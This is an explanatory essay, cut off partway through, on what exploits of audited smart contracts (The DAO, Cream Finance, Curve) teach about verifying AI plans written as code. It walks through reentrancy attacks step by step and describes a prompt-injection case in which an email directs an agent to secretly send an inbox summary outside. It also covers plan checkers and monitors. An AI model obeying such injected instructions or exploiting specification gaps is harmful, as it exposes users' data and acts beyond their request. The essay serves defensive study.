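# What exploits of public, audited smart contracts teach about reviewing AI plans written as code

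## Smart contracts, audits and AI plans written as code

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and runs as written when someone calls it. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, and Ethereum is the best-known one for smart contracts. People use these contracts to lend, trade and pool money without a bank or broker. Many teams publish their code and pay specialists to check it before release, and some also use software to prove parts of it correct. Attackers have still taken billions of dollars through smart contracts or the systems around them.

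Some researchers in AI safety want an AI system to write what it intends to do as a program, a *code plan*, which people or other programs can review before it runs. Smart contracts offer about a decade of evidence on how much such a review would catch.

### How a smart contract works

*Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on ethereum.org, defines a contract as code and data at a particular address on the blockchain. The data might record how much each user has deposited. The contract also has its own balance in ether, Ethereum's currency. The guide's sample program is a cupcake vending machine that starts with a hundred cupcakes, sells them to anyone who pays at least one ether each, and lets only its owner refill it.

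*Solidity I*, a Czech Technical University course page on the main contract language, describes Ethereum's two kinds of account. A person's account is controlled by whoever has its private key, a secret number used for signing. A contract's account has no key and is controlled only by its code. Only a key holder can start a transaction, a signed instruction to send money or call a function. A contract runs only when called, but it can then call a second contract, which can call a third. Only the direct caller counts as a contract's caller, so if Alice calls contract A and A calls contract B, B's caller is A, not Alice.

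The whole chain of calls is a single transaction, which is final once it succeeds. If any step fails, the network undoes every change, and the sender loses only the fee for the computation. This guarantees developers that a batch of ten payments can never stop halfway. It also means that an attack that fails partway costs the attacker little.

Developers write contracts in a readable language such as Solidity. Ethereum cannot run this source code directly, so a compiler translates it into *bytecode*, a string of low-level machine instructions that is stored on the blockchain. The bytecode is public, but few people can understand it.

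Any contract can also call and build on any other without permission, which is known as *composability*. *Smart contract composability*, another ethereum.org guide, gives the example of a developer who needs to swap one currency for another and calls the contracts of Uniswap, an existing exchange. This saves a great deal of work, but it means that no reviewer can list all the programs that will one day call a contract, some of which attackers will write to exploit it.

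Nobody can edit a program once it is on the blockchain. This protects users from developers who would change the rules, but it also prevents developers from fixing a faulty contract in place. *Upgrading smart contracts* describes the main workarounds. A team can deploy a corrected copy, move the data across and persuade everyone to switch. More often, it uses a *proxy*, a contract that holds the money and records but runs code from a second contract, whose address it stores. Whoever controls the proxy can change that address. Users then call the same contract as before but get different behaviour, although no deployed program has changed.

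### What publication, audit and proof each establish

A very small contract is enough to show what the three usual kinds of scrutiny do. This one accepts deposits and pays them back.

```
contract Box {
    mapping(address => uint) balances;

    function deposit() public payable {
        balances[msg.sender] += msg.value;
    }

    function withdraw(uint amount) public {
        require(balances[msg.sender] >= amount);
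        balances[msg.sender] -= amount;
        (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
        require(ok);
    }
}
```

Here `msg.sender` is the caller and `msg.value` is the money sent with the call. A `require` line cancels the whole transaction if its condition is false. The line before the last `require` sends the money and, if the recipient is a contract, also runs the recipient's code.

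If the team puts this text on its website, a visitor has no reason yet to think that it matches the bytecode at the contract's address. *Published source* is source code that a blockchain explorer, a website for looking up what is on the chain, has matched to the deployed program. The explorer compiles the source again with the same settings and compares the result with the bytecode on the chain. *Verifying smart contracts* describes this procedure step by step. Etherscan, the most used explorer, labels a contract "Verified" once its source has been matched.

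"Verified" here is easily confused with "formally verified", which means that somebody has proved properties of the code. Etherscan would give the same label to a version of Box that sent every deposit to its author. *What is source code verification?*, from the open-source matching service Sourcify, warns that a verified contract is not necessarily safe to use. Comments and variable names do not appear in the instructions, so a dishonest author can publish misleading ones and still get a match. A stricter comparison, which includes a fingerprint of the original files, closes this gap, but most developers do not know of it, and the looser match has been more common.

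An *audit* is a paid review of a specified version of a program's source code by outside specialists. An auditor of Box would check things that comparing bytecode can't show, such as whether anyone can withdraw another person's money and whether the balance goes down before or after the payment goes out. The auditors report each fault they find, with the likely damage and a suggested fix. Some audits are open contests. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) describes Code4rena, a platform that has covered more than 450 codebases, where reviewers compete for a prize pool and independent judges check their findings.

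The client gets a statement that certain people read certain files and found certain faults. The files, their version and the questions the auditors asked make up the *audit scope*. If the team later puts Box behind a proxy and swaps in new instructions, the old report does not cover them. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026), a study of attacks on financial contracts, therefore limits the assurance from an audit to one artifact at one time. Reading source code cannot reveal some dangers, and *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) names stolen keys and phishing among them.

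*Formal verification* is a machine-checked proof that code satisfies stated properties under stated assumptions. It needs a *specification*, a statement, separate from the code, of what the program should do. Much of a specification usually consists of *invariants*, properties that must hold before and after every operation. The natural invariant for Box is that the recorded balances never add up to more than the money in the contract. *Formal verification of smart contracts made easy*, a workshop for Ethereum developers by Dimitrov, Permenev and colleagues, used nearly the same property as its example.

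To prove the invariant, let S be the sum of the recorded balances and B the money that Box holds. At the start S is zero, so S ≤ B. A deposit of amount v adds v to both. A withdrawal of amount a goes through only if the caller's balance is at least a, and then it subtracts a from both. Both operations preserve S ≤ B, so it holds after any sequence of calls. Outside code starts to run when Box sends the money, but by then both S and B have gone down, so the invariant still holds even if that code calls straight back into Box. It would not hold if Box subtracted from the balance after the payment. An ordering fault of that kind let an attacker into The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contract, in 2016.

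Testing could never establish this, because a test tries only chosen inputs. The argument above covers every amount, every caller and every order of calls, a difference that *Formal verification of smart contracts* stresses in its comparison of the two methods. But the proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. If Box had a third function that let its author move any depositor's balance into the author's own, the sum S would stay the same. The invariant would still hold and the proof would still succeed, even though the author could take everyone's money. A version of Box that refused every withdrawal would also pass. To exclude it, the specification needs a second kind of property, called *liveness*, which requires that something good eventually happens, in this case that depositors can get their money out.

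So the hard part may be deciding what to prove. Bernardi, Dor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Bugs Automatically in Smart Contracts with Parameterized Invariants*, reported exactly that from their work with a commercial prover made by the company Certora. They found stating the properties harder than checking them, and noted that most deployed contracts had no formal specification at all. A good invariant could be very productive, though. For an early test release of the lending system MakerDAO, they required the payments recorded across all auctions to equal the tokens that the auction contract held, which is close kin to the rule for Box. The prover found a violation. The function that opened an auction recorded an opening bid without collecting it. The designers had expected opening bids of zero, but anyone could open an auction with a larger one. (Human auditors and bounty hunters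 found the fault independently.)

The same team checked 24 kinds of token for a limit on the total supply, and eight failed. In two of the eight, the limit depended on a value returned by another contract, so it could change from one moment to the next. In the other six, it depended on assumptions, not recorded on the blockchain, about who would create new tokens.

### Why an AI system would write its plan as a program

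An AI agent is usually a language model that chooses an action, reads the result and chooses the next. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* shows how this can go wrong with an agent that has two tools, one to fetch email and one to send it. The user asks for a summary of the inbox, where one message tells the agent to send the summary to an outside address without telling the user. The agent does so because the model can't reliably tell the user's instructions from other text it reads.

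Meijer would have the model write its whole plan (fetch the messages, summarise them, return the summary) before it reads any mail. A hostile email then arrives too late to add a step. A checker can also inspect the plan before it runs and reject it if it would send the mailbox's contents to an outside address. Meijer calls this order "generate, verify, then execute". He concedes that nobody had formally measured how this affects an agent's usefulness, but he expects planning in code to help.

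Eric Drexler makes a broader case for dividing the work. In the "open agency" he proposes, some models generate a variety of plans on request, other models and people compare and criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps within a budget and a schedule. Much thinking about AI risk instead assumes a single agent that forms its plans internally, where nobody can read them, and then carries them out. In an open agency, a plan has to pass from one party to the next, so it must exist outside the model in a form the next party can use, and critics can reject a plan that is badly explained. One very capable model could fill several of these roles, so the scheme does not depend on keeping each component weak. The plans do not have to be programs, but a program is an attractive choice because a machine can both check it and run it.

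Working systems of this type now exist. In *SPA* (2026), a model writes plans in a deliberately restricted language that does not allow arbitrary computation, so a checker can decide whether a plan is safe without running it. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) goes further by linking the check to formal verification.

In Soteria, a language model proposes a plan as a set of steps, with conditions that decide which step comes next. In one example, a customer asks to cancel an airline booking. The airline allows this only within 24 hours of booking, and only after the agent has confirmed that the passenger has not flown any part of the trip. The faulty plan looks up the booking, works out its age, and cancels if the age is 24 hours or less. It looks sensible, but it never checks for flown flights. An automated prover checks every path the plan could take, testing that each tool call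 meets the tool's stated requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every policy rule is obeyed. It rejects the cancellation plan before any tool has run and returns the reason to the model, which has eight retries. Once a plan passes, an agent run by a language model carries it out, while a monitor checks each action against the rules and blocks any that would break them.

He and colleagues tested this with four language models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail service and computer work. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56% for the best rival method. It had no violations on any task with any model. That result is less impressive than it looks, because the monitor blocks any action that would break the written rules, and violations are counted using those same rules. The increase in completed tasks is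 better evidence that the plans help.

He and colleagues also tested the system with parts of it switched off. On the airline tasks, unchecked plans led to 13 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 27 with Gemini 3 Flash. Checking the plans in advance reduced these only to 10 and 24. Some plans never fully passed the check, and the model that carries them out can depart from them unless the operator turns on a strict mode. Only the monitor brought the count to zero, so approving a plan did little without some control over what then ran.

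Soteria has the same weakness as Box's proof. A language model drafts the rules from the company's policy documents and people correct them, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. When the researchers audited their results, they still found that they had encoded some rules wrongly and left others out. The guarantee also depends on each tool behaving as its description states.

Meijer gives an example of how an incomplete specification can allow an unwanted plan. The user wants to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt, and the specification requires that neither exist afterwards. The model writes a plan that deletes every text file. This plan is shorter than one that names both files, and it satisfies the specification. To rule it out, somebody has to add that all other files must stay unchanged, which is so obvious to a person that it is easy to omit.

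### Contracts as a test of reviewable code

Experiments like these are small and recent, and the researchers choose the tasks. Smart contracts are a much harsher test of reviewable code. The programs are public, the reviewers are paid, and whoever first finds a fault the reviewers missed can profit from it. An overlooked fault can go unnoticed for years in most software, but in a contract that holds millions of dollars it tends to lead to a theft. A public ledger records every step of the attack, so others can study it. The comparison with AI plans has limits. An important one is that a contract stays open to strangers indefinitely, while a plan may run once for the person who asked for it.

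Linking smart contract exploits to AI has some precedent. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, lists the hack of The DAO and reproduces Daian's *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (2016) among its reports. The DAO contained no AI model. It was a published program, and the attacker took the money by calling one of its functions.

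## The DAO, 2016: two functions that were unsafe together

The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation") was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and had no managers. People sent it ether and received tokens, which let them vote on which projects the fund should pay for. The code came from Slock.it, a German start-up working on locks that people could open and rent out through a blockchain. The lead developer, Jentzsch (2016), recalled in *The History of the DAO and Lessons Learned* that the company at first meant to raise money only for itself. The team then published a general version that anyone could audit or use, several people put copies on the blockchain, and the community picked one at random. In four weeks that copy took in about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million, some ten times what anyone had expected.

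To withdraw their money, members had to *split* from the fund, which took 34 days, as Mark, Zamfir and Sirer explained in *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on “The DAO”* (2016). A member opened a split proposal and waited at least seven days. (There was a vote, but its result made no difference.) The member then called `splitDAO`, which moved their share of the ether into a new contract with the same code, a "child DAO". The ether had to stay there for another 27 days.

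Many people had looked at the code by then. Emin Gün Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell University, wrote on the day of the attack that Slock.it had had the designer of the Solidity language review it (*Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, Hacking Distributed). Slock.it also announced a review by Deja vu Security, though it is unclear how thorough this was. Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016) noted that the only report Slock.it linked to was three pages long. Deja vu's head would not discuss the work without the client's consent. After the attack, Stephan Tual, Slock.it's chief operating officer, was shocked that "thousands of pairs of eyes" had missed the fault.

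Mark, Zamfir and Sirer had been the most searching public critics. On 26 May, three weeks before the attack, they asked for a halt to all funding proposals until seven problems, mostly with incentives, were dealt with. For example, anyone who voted on a proposal could not leave the fund until voting closed, so a member who disliked a proposal had a reason to leave instead of voting against it. They even found that a "stalker" could abuse splitting by buying into a victim's child DAO and blocking the victim from getting the money out. But they were looking at how people might exploit the fund's rules, and the attacker exploited the order in which the code carried out those rules.

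### Paying before debiting

The attacker used *reentrancy*, in which a program calls outside code and that code calls back into the program before the first call has finished updating the program's records. A small change to Box, the deposit contract from the previous section, shows how this works. The new function pays out the caller's whole balance before it records the debit.

```
function withdrawAll() public {
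    uint amount = balances[msg.sender];                 // look up
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");   // pay
    require(ok);
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;                           // debit
}
```

About a week before the attack, Peter Vessenes, a Bitcoin entrepreneur, published a very similar function as a warning. A user named BokkyPooBah reproduced it on a question-and-answer site for Ethereum developers.

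Suppose the contract holds 100 coins, of which 10 belong to the attacker, who deposited them through a second contract. Whenever the second contract receives money, it runs code that simply calls `withdrawAll` again.

| Call | Attacker's balance on record | Total paid to attacker | Left in the contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
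| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| 7 | 10 | 70 | 30 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The balance on record stays at 10 because none of the calls has moved past the payment line yet. After the tenth payment, the attacker's code stops calling, since an eleventh payment would fail and could undo the whole transaction. The ten calls then finish, starting with the most recent, and each sets the attacker's balance to zero. The other depositors still have 90 coins on record, but the contract is empty.

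Checking the invariant from the previous section would have revealed this fault even to somebody who had never heard of reentrancy. After the first payment, while the attacker's code is running, the recorded balances add up to 100 but the contract holds 90.

The fix is to debit the balance before making the payment. The second call then pays nothing because the balance is already zero. ConsenSys Diligence, a company that audits smart contracts, advises developers as a general rule to finish all internal work before calling an outside function. The attacker's code still runs in the corrected version, because sending zero coins to a contract still calls it. This does no harm here because the contract has no other way to pay out, but The DAO did have one.

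How a contract sends the money also matters. Ethereum charges for computation in units called *gas*, and a program can do only as much as its gas allows. At the time, Solidity's `send` command passed the recipient too little gas to make another withdrawal, but `call.value` by default passed on all the gas the transaction had left. Reitwiessner (2016), in *Smart Contract Security*, explained this difference a week before the attack and marked `call.value` as vulnerable to this kind of attack. The DAO used `call.value` to pay rewards.

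### The attack on 17 June

The function for leaving the fund also moved the money before updating the records. This is an abridged version with some names shortened.

```
function splitDAO(...) {
    uint fundsToBeMoved =
        balances[msg.sender] * splitBalance / splitSupply;
    newDAO.createTokenProxy.value(fundsToBeMoved)(msg.sender); // 1. move ether
    withdrawRewardFor(msg.sender);                             // 2. pay reward
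    balances[msg.sender] = 0;                                  // 3. debit
}
```

Step 1 sends ether to the child DAO. This is an outside call, but the child DAO runs a copy of the fund's own code, so it will not call back maliciously. Step 2 is the dangerous one, although it looks even safer because it only calls another of the fund's own functions, `withdrawRewardFor`, which pays the departing member a share of any profits. A programmer had added the comment "be nice, and get his rewards". `withdrawRewardFor` hands the payment to a separate reward account, which sends it with `call.value`. If the member is a contract, its code runs at this point, before step 3.

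The attacker's contract called `splitDAO` again for the same proposal. The second call moved another share of ether into the child DAO and then paid another reward, which ran the attacker's code again, and so on.

Each call worked out the amount to move in the same way:

fundsToBeMoved = (caller's tokens × splitBalance) ÷ splitSupply

Here splitBalance is the ether in the fund and splitSupply is the number of tokens in existence. The contract stored both with the proposal once, before the first payment, so neither changed as ether left the fund. Only a change in the caller's tokens could have changed the result, and the line that set those tokens to zero came last. For a member who owned a thousandth of the tokens in a fund of 12 million ether, the formula would give 12,000 ether on the first call and again on the thirtieth.

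The rewards were almost worthless. Daian went through the reward account's transactions and found many payments of 0.00000002 ether to the attacker's two contracts, one payment for each nested call. Almost all of the stolen ether left in step 1, and the reward mattered only because paying it let the attacker's code run.

Ethereum limits how deeply calls can nest, and Daian estimated that this limited each round to about thirty repeats. The calls would then finish, and step 3 would set the attacker's token balance to zero. The attacker avoided losing the tokens by using a third function, `transfer`, which let members send tokens to one another. In the deepest call, the attacker's contract moved its tokens to the second contract. Step 3 then had no effect because the first contract's balance was already zero, and the attacker could use the tokens for another round.

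The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund. The security firm WithSecure (2016) valued the stolen ether at $53 million. The holding period on the child DAO gave Ethereum's users time to return the money by changing the ledger.

### What people knew beforehand

Reentrancy was known before the DAO attack. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, recalled that a colleague, Andrew Miller, had warned about it in August 2014. The security company Least Authority had also identified it in an audit of the Ethereum virtual machine, which runs contracts.

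CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) traces how the warning reached The DAO in June 2016 through a chain of acquaintances and strangers. A developer called chriseth mentioned an attack on wallet contracts, and Vessenes wrote about it on a blog. Developers at MakerDAO, the lending project, read the post and tried the attack on their own code, and it worked. Then eththrowa, a member of The DAO's forum, saw their report and confirmed that The DAO's code for paying rewards had the same fault. Slock.it posted a link to a fix a day later.

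Reitwiessner, who led the development of Solidity, published the explanation of `send` and `call.value` on 10 June. It included a corrected contract that sets the record to zero before it sends the money and restores it if the transfer fails. The post also mentioned The DAO's contract, but only for the way it handled voting, and didn't connect it to the fault.

On 12 June Tual wrote that this was "NOT an issue that is putting any DAO funds at risk today", as ITPro's *Hacker makes off with $60 million in cryptocurrency* later reported. Slock.it argued that the fault was in the payment of rewards, and that there was nothing to steal because the fund had not yet made any investments that could produce rewards. This was correct about the reward account, but `splitDAO` called the same reward function while moving ether out of the main fund.

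Three days later ForkLog's *The DAO Eliminates Vulnerability That Allowed Endless Withdrawals from Some Accounts* (2016) reported the problem as solved. Tual credited open development with the "rapid identification, isolation and resolution of potential vulnerabilities". But the program that held the money had not changed. The fix was in version 1.1, in a public repository, and nobody could edit version 1.0 on the blockchain. Gerard's *The DAO* notes that a change needed two weeks' consensus from the members. Slock.it announced version 1.1 on 13 June, so the members could not have adopted it before 27 June, ten days after the attack.

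The attacker's preparations were public too. Like any other member, the attacker had to open a split proposal and wait a week. Proposal 59, titled "Lonely, so Lonely", must have been open by 10 June, so it was publicly visible while developers were discussing the fault it would be used to exploit. *The DAO hack* (Junion, 2021) notes that nobody else joined the split. This was no reason for suspicion, because people who wanted their money back routinely split off alone. A split proposal asked for no ether and only named a new curator, the person who decides which addresses a fund may pay. The harmful instructions were in a separate contract that would later call `splitDAO`, so the proposal that members had a week to review contained no fault.

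### A fix that left the fund open

`withdrawRewardFor` calculates a member's share of everything the reward account has ever received and subtracts what it has already paid that member. Version 1.0 sent the difference and then recorded the payment, and version 1.1 swapped those two lines.

This is the standard fix, and it worked for that function. A member who called back could no longer collect the same reward twice, because the second calculation came to zero. But Daian pointed out that version 1.1 was still vulnerable to a similar attack. When the reward was zero, the function still sent a payment of zero, which ran the attacker's code with enough gas to call `splitDAO` again. Since `splitDAO` had not yet debited the attacker's tokens, it would move another full share of ether.

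The same detail undermines Slock.it's reassurance that there were no rewards to steal. Even in version 1.0, the function stopped without paying only if the member's share was less than the amount already paid. With no rewards, both numbers are zero, so the function would have continued and called the attacker's contract. The attack would have worked even without the tiny payments that Daian found.

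If step 3 had been moved above step 2, departing members would have lost any reward they were owed, because the reward function calculates the reward from the member's token balance, which would already have been set to zero. That may be why the lines were in this order. A safe version would calculate both the share of the fund and the reward, update every record, and only then send anything. Updating records first is easy within a short function, but harder when one function needs the old value of a record that another has to change.

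*Known Attacks*, a page in a guide to Ethereum security, advises developers to treat any function that calls an untrusted contract as itself untrusted. In The DAO, the reward account's payment function is untrusted because it calls the member's contract, and `withdrawRewardFor` is untrusted because it calls that function. `splitDAO` must therefore finish updating its own records before it calls `withdrawRewardFor`. Version 1.1 broke this rule, even though the function that Slock.it had repaired was now correct.

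### Why the reviewers missed it

Daian thought so many people had missed the attack probably because reviewers tend to read functions one at a time. They assume that a call to a safe function will do what it should, so they do not ask what else might happen during the call.

The history of the fix is good evidence for this. By 13 June, Slock.it's developers knew about reentrancy and knew that the reward function was open to it. They repaired that function but did not follow the calls back up to `splitDAO`. Tual also knew of the danger when he gave his reassurance, but he too considered only what the reward function could pay out.

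The explanation is less convincing for the earlier reviews. In version 1.0 the reward function was unsafe on its own, because it paid before it recorded the payment. A reviewer who knew about reentrancy should have found the fault by reading only that function and the payment function it called. It seems more likely that few reviewers were looking for it. Reitwiessner admitted in June that some patterns Solidity developers had at first considered best practice had turned out to be dangerous. The warnings existed, but reviewers did not yet routinely check for the problem.

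Following calls from function to function is also harder when an attacker controls some of the code. Cecchetti, Yao and colleagues later wrote in *Compositional Security for Reentrant Applications* that programmers do not know how to write code that stays secure when combined with malicious code. One established way to protect such combinations is to track how information flows between trusted and untrusted parts, but this fails when the untrusted part can call back into the trusted one. The paper proposes a formal definition of reentrancy and a security condition to deal with it.

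Sirer offered a different diagnosis on the day of the attack. The DAO had no specification separate from its code, and the code had hardly any comments. Sirer argued that without a statement of what the program should do, there is no way to tell a bug from a feature, and that the attacker had just understood the code better than its developers did.

The fund's own terms supported this view, since they stated that the code overrode any description of it. In a letter reprinted by WithSecure, someone claiming to be the attacker quoted those terms and thanked The DAO for a "feature" that rewards splitting with extra ether. Junion reported that the letter's signature was invalid.

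Sirer's argument is a weak explanation of why people missed the fault. Nobody needed a specification to see that a member should not receive the same share thirty times. MakerDAO's developers, eththrowa and Slock.it all recognised the callback as a vulnerability, and Slock.it wrote a fix. They had difficulty seeing how far the vulnerability extended.

A complete specification may not have been possible anyway. Two days after the attack, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin in effect replied to Sirer in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016). He defined theft from a contract as a difference between what its developers intended and what they implemented, and argued that people's intentions are too complex to write down in full. He took this idea from research on friendly AI, which worries that a very capable system will find whatever its instructions fail to exclude. For example, a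 rule that nobody may take 10,000 ether from a fund would also stop the fund from paying that sum for a service its members had approved. So no one could prove mathematically that a contract is fair, though Buterin thought that proofs of narrower properties would be useful.

Sirer's point is stronger when applied to those narrower properties. A rule that each token's share of ether can leave the fund only once would have covered this attack without mentioning reentrancy, rewards or any particular function. Anyone trying to prove that the code obeyed it would have had to ask what could happen between the movement of the ether and the debit, and would have found the payment in step 2. The repaired code in version 1.1 would have failed the same test. Few developers in 2016 could have attempted such a proof. Sirer recalled that most of them relied on intuition and wrote code quickly, and that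 audits became standard practice only after The DAO.

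## Cream Finance and Curve: reentrancy after the defence was known

After The DAO, developers had two standard defences against reentrancy. One was to update every record before making a payment. This is not always possible, because what a function records may depend on the result of an outside call. The other was a *reentrancy lock*, a flag that a function sets when it starts and clears when it finishes. Any call that arrives while the flag is set fails. The code below adds a lock to the unsafe withdrawal function from the previous section.

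```
bool locked;

function withdrawAll() public {
    require(!locked);
    locked = true;
    uint amount = balances[msg.sender];                 // look up
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");   // pay
    require(ok);
    balances[msg.sender] = 0;                           // debit
    locked = false;
}
```

If the recipient's code calls `withdrawAll` again during the payment, the second call fails at the first line. But if the contract also has a `transfer` function without a lock, like The DAO's, an attacker could call it during the payment to move the 10 coins still on record to another account, then withdraw them again from there. To prevent this, every function that uses the balances has to check the same flag.

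*Tridirectional Discriminating-Power Formal Verification of Smart Contract Reentrancy Defense* (2026) reports that automated tools now detect attacks reasonably well when the attacker re-enters a single function, but still do less well when the attack involves several functions or one that only reads data. The thefts from Cream Finance and Curve involved several functions, and Cream's lending code and Curve's trading code both relied on locks.

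### A token that called its recipient

Cream Finance was a lending service that used a copy of the code of an older lender, Compound. Users deposited one currency as collateral and borrowed another. Each currency had its own contract, called a market, and a shared controller checked that a borrower's collateral covered their debts in all the markets. Compound's borrowing function, much abridged, worked in this order:

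```
function borrowFresh(address borrower, uint amount) {
    // ask the controller whether the collateral is sufficient
    doTransferOut(borrower, amount);                // 1. send tokens
    accountBorrows[borrower].principal = newDebt;   // 2. record debt
}
```

Step 1 calls the token's own contract to move some tokens. For most tokens this only changes two balances, so it does not look like a call to untrusted code. In February 2021, however, Cream started to accept AMP, a token that the payments network Flexa uses as collateral. AMP follows the design of the ERC-777 token standard, under which the token contract notifies the recipient of a transfer by calling the recipient's code. A borrower that was itself a contract could therefore run code between steps 1 and 2.

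An attacker did this in 17 transactions on 30 August 2021. Rekt's *Cream Finance* gives the amounts for one of them:

1. The attacker's contract, A, took a flash loan of 500 ether (a loan without collateral that it had to repay within the same transaction) and deposited it with Cream.
2. A borrowed 19.48 million AMP. Cream sent the tokens before recording the debt.
3. The AMP contract notified A, whose code immediately asked for a loan of 355 ether. The controller saw 500 ether of collateral and no AMP debt, so it approved the loan.
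4. Cream recorded both loans, which together exceeded the collateral.
5. A gave half of its AMP to a second contract, B, which used it to repay part of A's loan. Compound's rules let anyone do this for a borrower with too little collateral and take some of the collateral at a discount. B received 187 ether and passed it to A.
6. A now had 542 ether. It repaid the flash loan and kept about 41 ether and 9.74 million AMP.

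In step 5, half of the AMP loan bought 187 ether at a discount, so the whole loan was worth a little less than 374 ether. Either loan alone could pass a check against 500 ether of collateral, but together they came to roughly 700.

Rekt ended with a researcher's suggestion that a lock on Cream's borrowing function would have prevented the theft. Compound's code already had locks, but each market had its own, so the ether market's lock was open during the attack even though the AMP market's was set. A discussion of Compound's code, copied in Lightrun's *ReEntrancy with multiple coordinating malicious cTokens*, had described this problem before the theft. On 17 August, a participant explained that an attacker didn't have to re-enter any individual market and only needed the controller to read a debt that one market had not yet updated. A single lock shared by all the markets would have stopped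 this. Swapping steps 1 and 2 would also have worked, a fix proposed in the discussion and recommended in Zellic's *Re-entrancy in Compound*.

Estimates of the loss differ. Cream first counted 418 million AMP and 1,308 ether. The security company Halborn put it at 462 million AMP and 2,805 ether, taken by the main attacker and a copycat. The Block's *Cream Finance exploited in $18.8 million flash loan attack* (2021) gives the loss as $18.8 million, and The Record's *Hackers steal $29 million from crypto-platform Cream Finance* (2021) gives it as more than $29 million. The $18.8 million is about what the main attacker's ether was worth afterwards. Cream lost $130 million in a separate attack on 27 October 2021, which Hephyrius.eth analysed in *Hack Analysis*.

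Several auditors had identified parts of the problem. OpenZeppelin (2019) reviewed Compound's code and correctly concluded that its locks prevented re-entry into the functions they guarded. It also warned that a badly designed token could let someone steal all the funds, and advised Compound to list the properties that a safe token must have. ConsenSys Diligence (2020) audited AMP and noted that attackers had already used ERC-777 notifications for reentrancy against other applications. Together, the two reports gave good reason to keep AMP out of a lender built on Compound's code. Trail of Bits audited Cream itself in January 2021, but Cream added AMP thirteen days after the audit's date.

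The security company PeckShield blamed the attack on a reentrancy bug "introduced by" AMP. Flexa's founder, Tyler Spalding, replied that AMP was working as intended, as Dale reported in *CREAM Finance Attack Leads to $23 Million Loss in AMP and ETH*. Halborn agreed with Spalding. Each contract could work safely with others, so the fault existed only in the combination. Cream was still the better place for a fix, because recording the debt first would have made it safe with either sort of token.

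The combination was live for more than six months before anyone attacked it. Halborn attributes the delay to Cream at first holding too little AMP to make the attack worthwhile. A fault like this can become dangerous as deposits grow, even if the code doesn't change.

Other lenders with copied code remained vulnerable despite the publicity. In March 2022 an attacker used reentrancy to take $11.7 million from two of them: Agave, a copy of the lender Aave, and Hundred Finance, another copy of Compound. Rekt's *Agave DAO, Hundred Finance* compared such copies to a house of cards.

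### Reading a price halfway through a withdrawal

Cream's controller made a bad decision because it read an out-of-date record in another contract of the same system. In *read-only reentrancy*, the contract that reads the bad value may belong to a different team. ChainSecurity's *Curve LP Oracle Manipulation* (2022) describes how this could have happened with Curve, an exchange whose users trade against shared pools of tokens.

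People who put tokens into a Curve pool receive shares in it, and some lending services accept those shares as collateral. To value them, a lender can call the pool's `get_virtual_price` function, which divides the value of the pool's tokens by the number of shares. For example, a pool might hold ether and stETH, a token worth about the same as ether. When someone who owns half of the shares withdraws, the pool cancels the shares, sends the ether and then sends the stETH. Curve's formula for the pool's value is more complicated than simple addition, but addition is enough to show the effect.

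| Moment | Ether in pool | stETH in pool | Shares | Value per share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the withdrawal | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.00 |
| Shares cancelled, ether sent | 50 | 100 | 100 | 1.50 |
| stETH sent | 50 | 50 | 100 | 1.00 |

An attacker's contract gets control when the ether arrives, which is the moment shown in the middle row. The pool locks every function that changes its records, so the attacker cannot make another deposit or withdrawal. But `get_virtual_price` changes nothing, so its developers had not locked it. The attacker can offer some remaining shares to a lender as collateral and borrow against a price that is 50% too high. A lock on the lender does not prevent this, because the attacker never re-enters the lender. *SmartReco* (2024), which presents a tool for detecting these attacks, includes a short example in which the victim's function has a lock and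 still calculates a balance from the wrong price.

The pool followed part of the usual advice by cancelling the shares before it paid anything out. This contributed to the problem, because the number of shares fell at once while the pool's holdings fell one payment at a time. The pool could not update its holdings in advance because it read them from its actual token balances.

The value of a share was supposed to rise over time and never fall. A test that compared the value before and after this withdrawal would have found nothing wrong, because the rule was broken only while the withdrawal was running.

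ChainSecurity found the problem while working on a client's code, when an unrelated fault reminded its researchers of this form of reentrancy. In April 2022 it warned Curve and the affected projects, which included MakerDAO. An attacker could realistically have doubled the reported value of shares in the ether and stETH pool, which alone put more than $100 million at risk. The lenders could not read the pool's lock directly, so most of them first called a cheap pool function protected by the lock, which would make their own transaction fail if a withdrawal was under way.

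ChainSecurity published the details in October 2022, once those projects were safe. Four months later, dForce, a lender that took prices from a Curve pool, lost $3.7 million in the same way. dForce had an audit report from February 2021, and CertiK's *Curve Conundrum* classed the fault as outside that audit's scope.

### A lock that failed after compilation

Curve's developers wrote its pools in Vyper, a smart contract language designed to be simple and easy to audit. Vyper has built-in locks. A developer writes `@nonreentrant('lock')` above a function, and all functions marked with the same lock name are supposed to share one flag. The compiler assigns the flag a location in the contract's storage.

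Vyperlang, the team behind the language, traced the fault to a series of repairs in 2021. Version 0.2.14 could store a flag in the same place as another value. In code from Yearn, an investment service, the flag shared its place with the management fee. A user noticed because Yearn's tests of the locks failed, and the team withdrew the release. In the next version, 0.2.15, the team moved the flags elsewhere but dropped a check on whether a lock's name already had a place. Without the check, every function got its own flag, whatever lock name the contract's developer had written.

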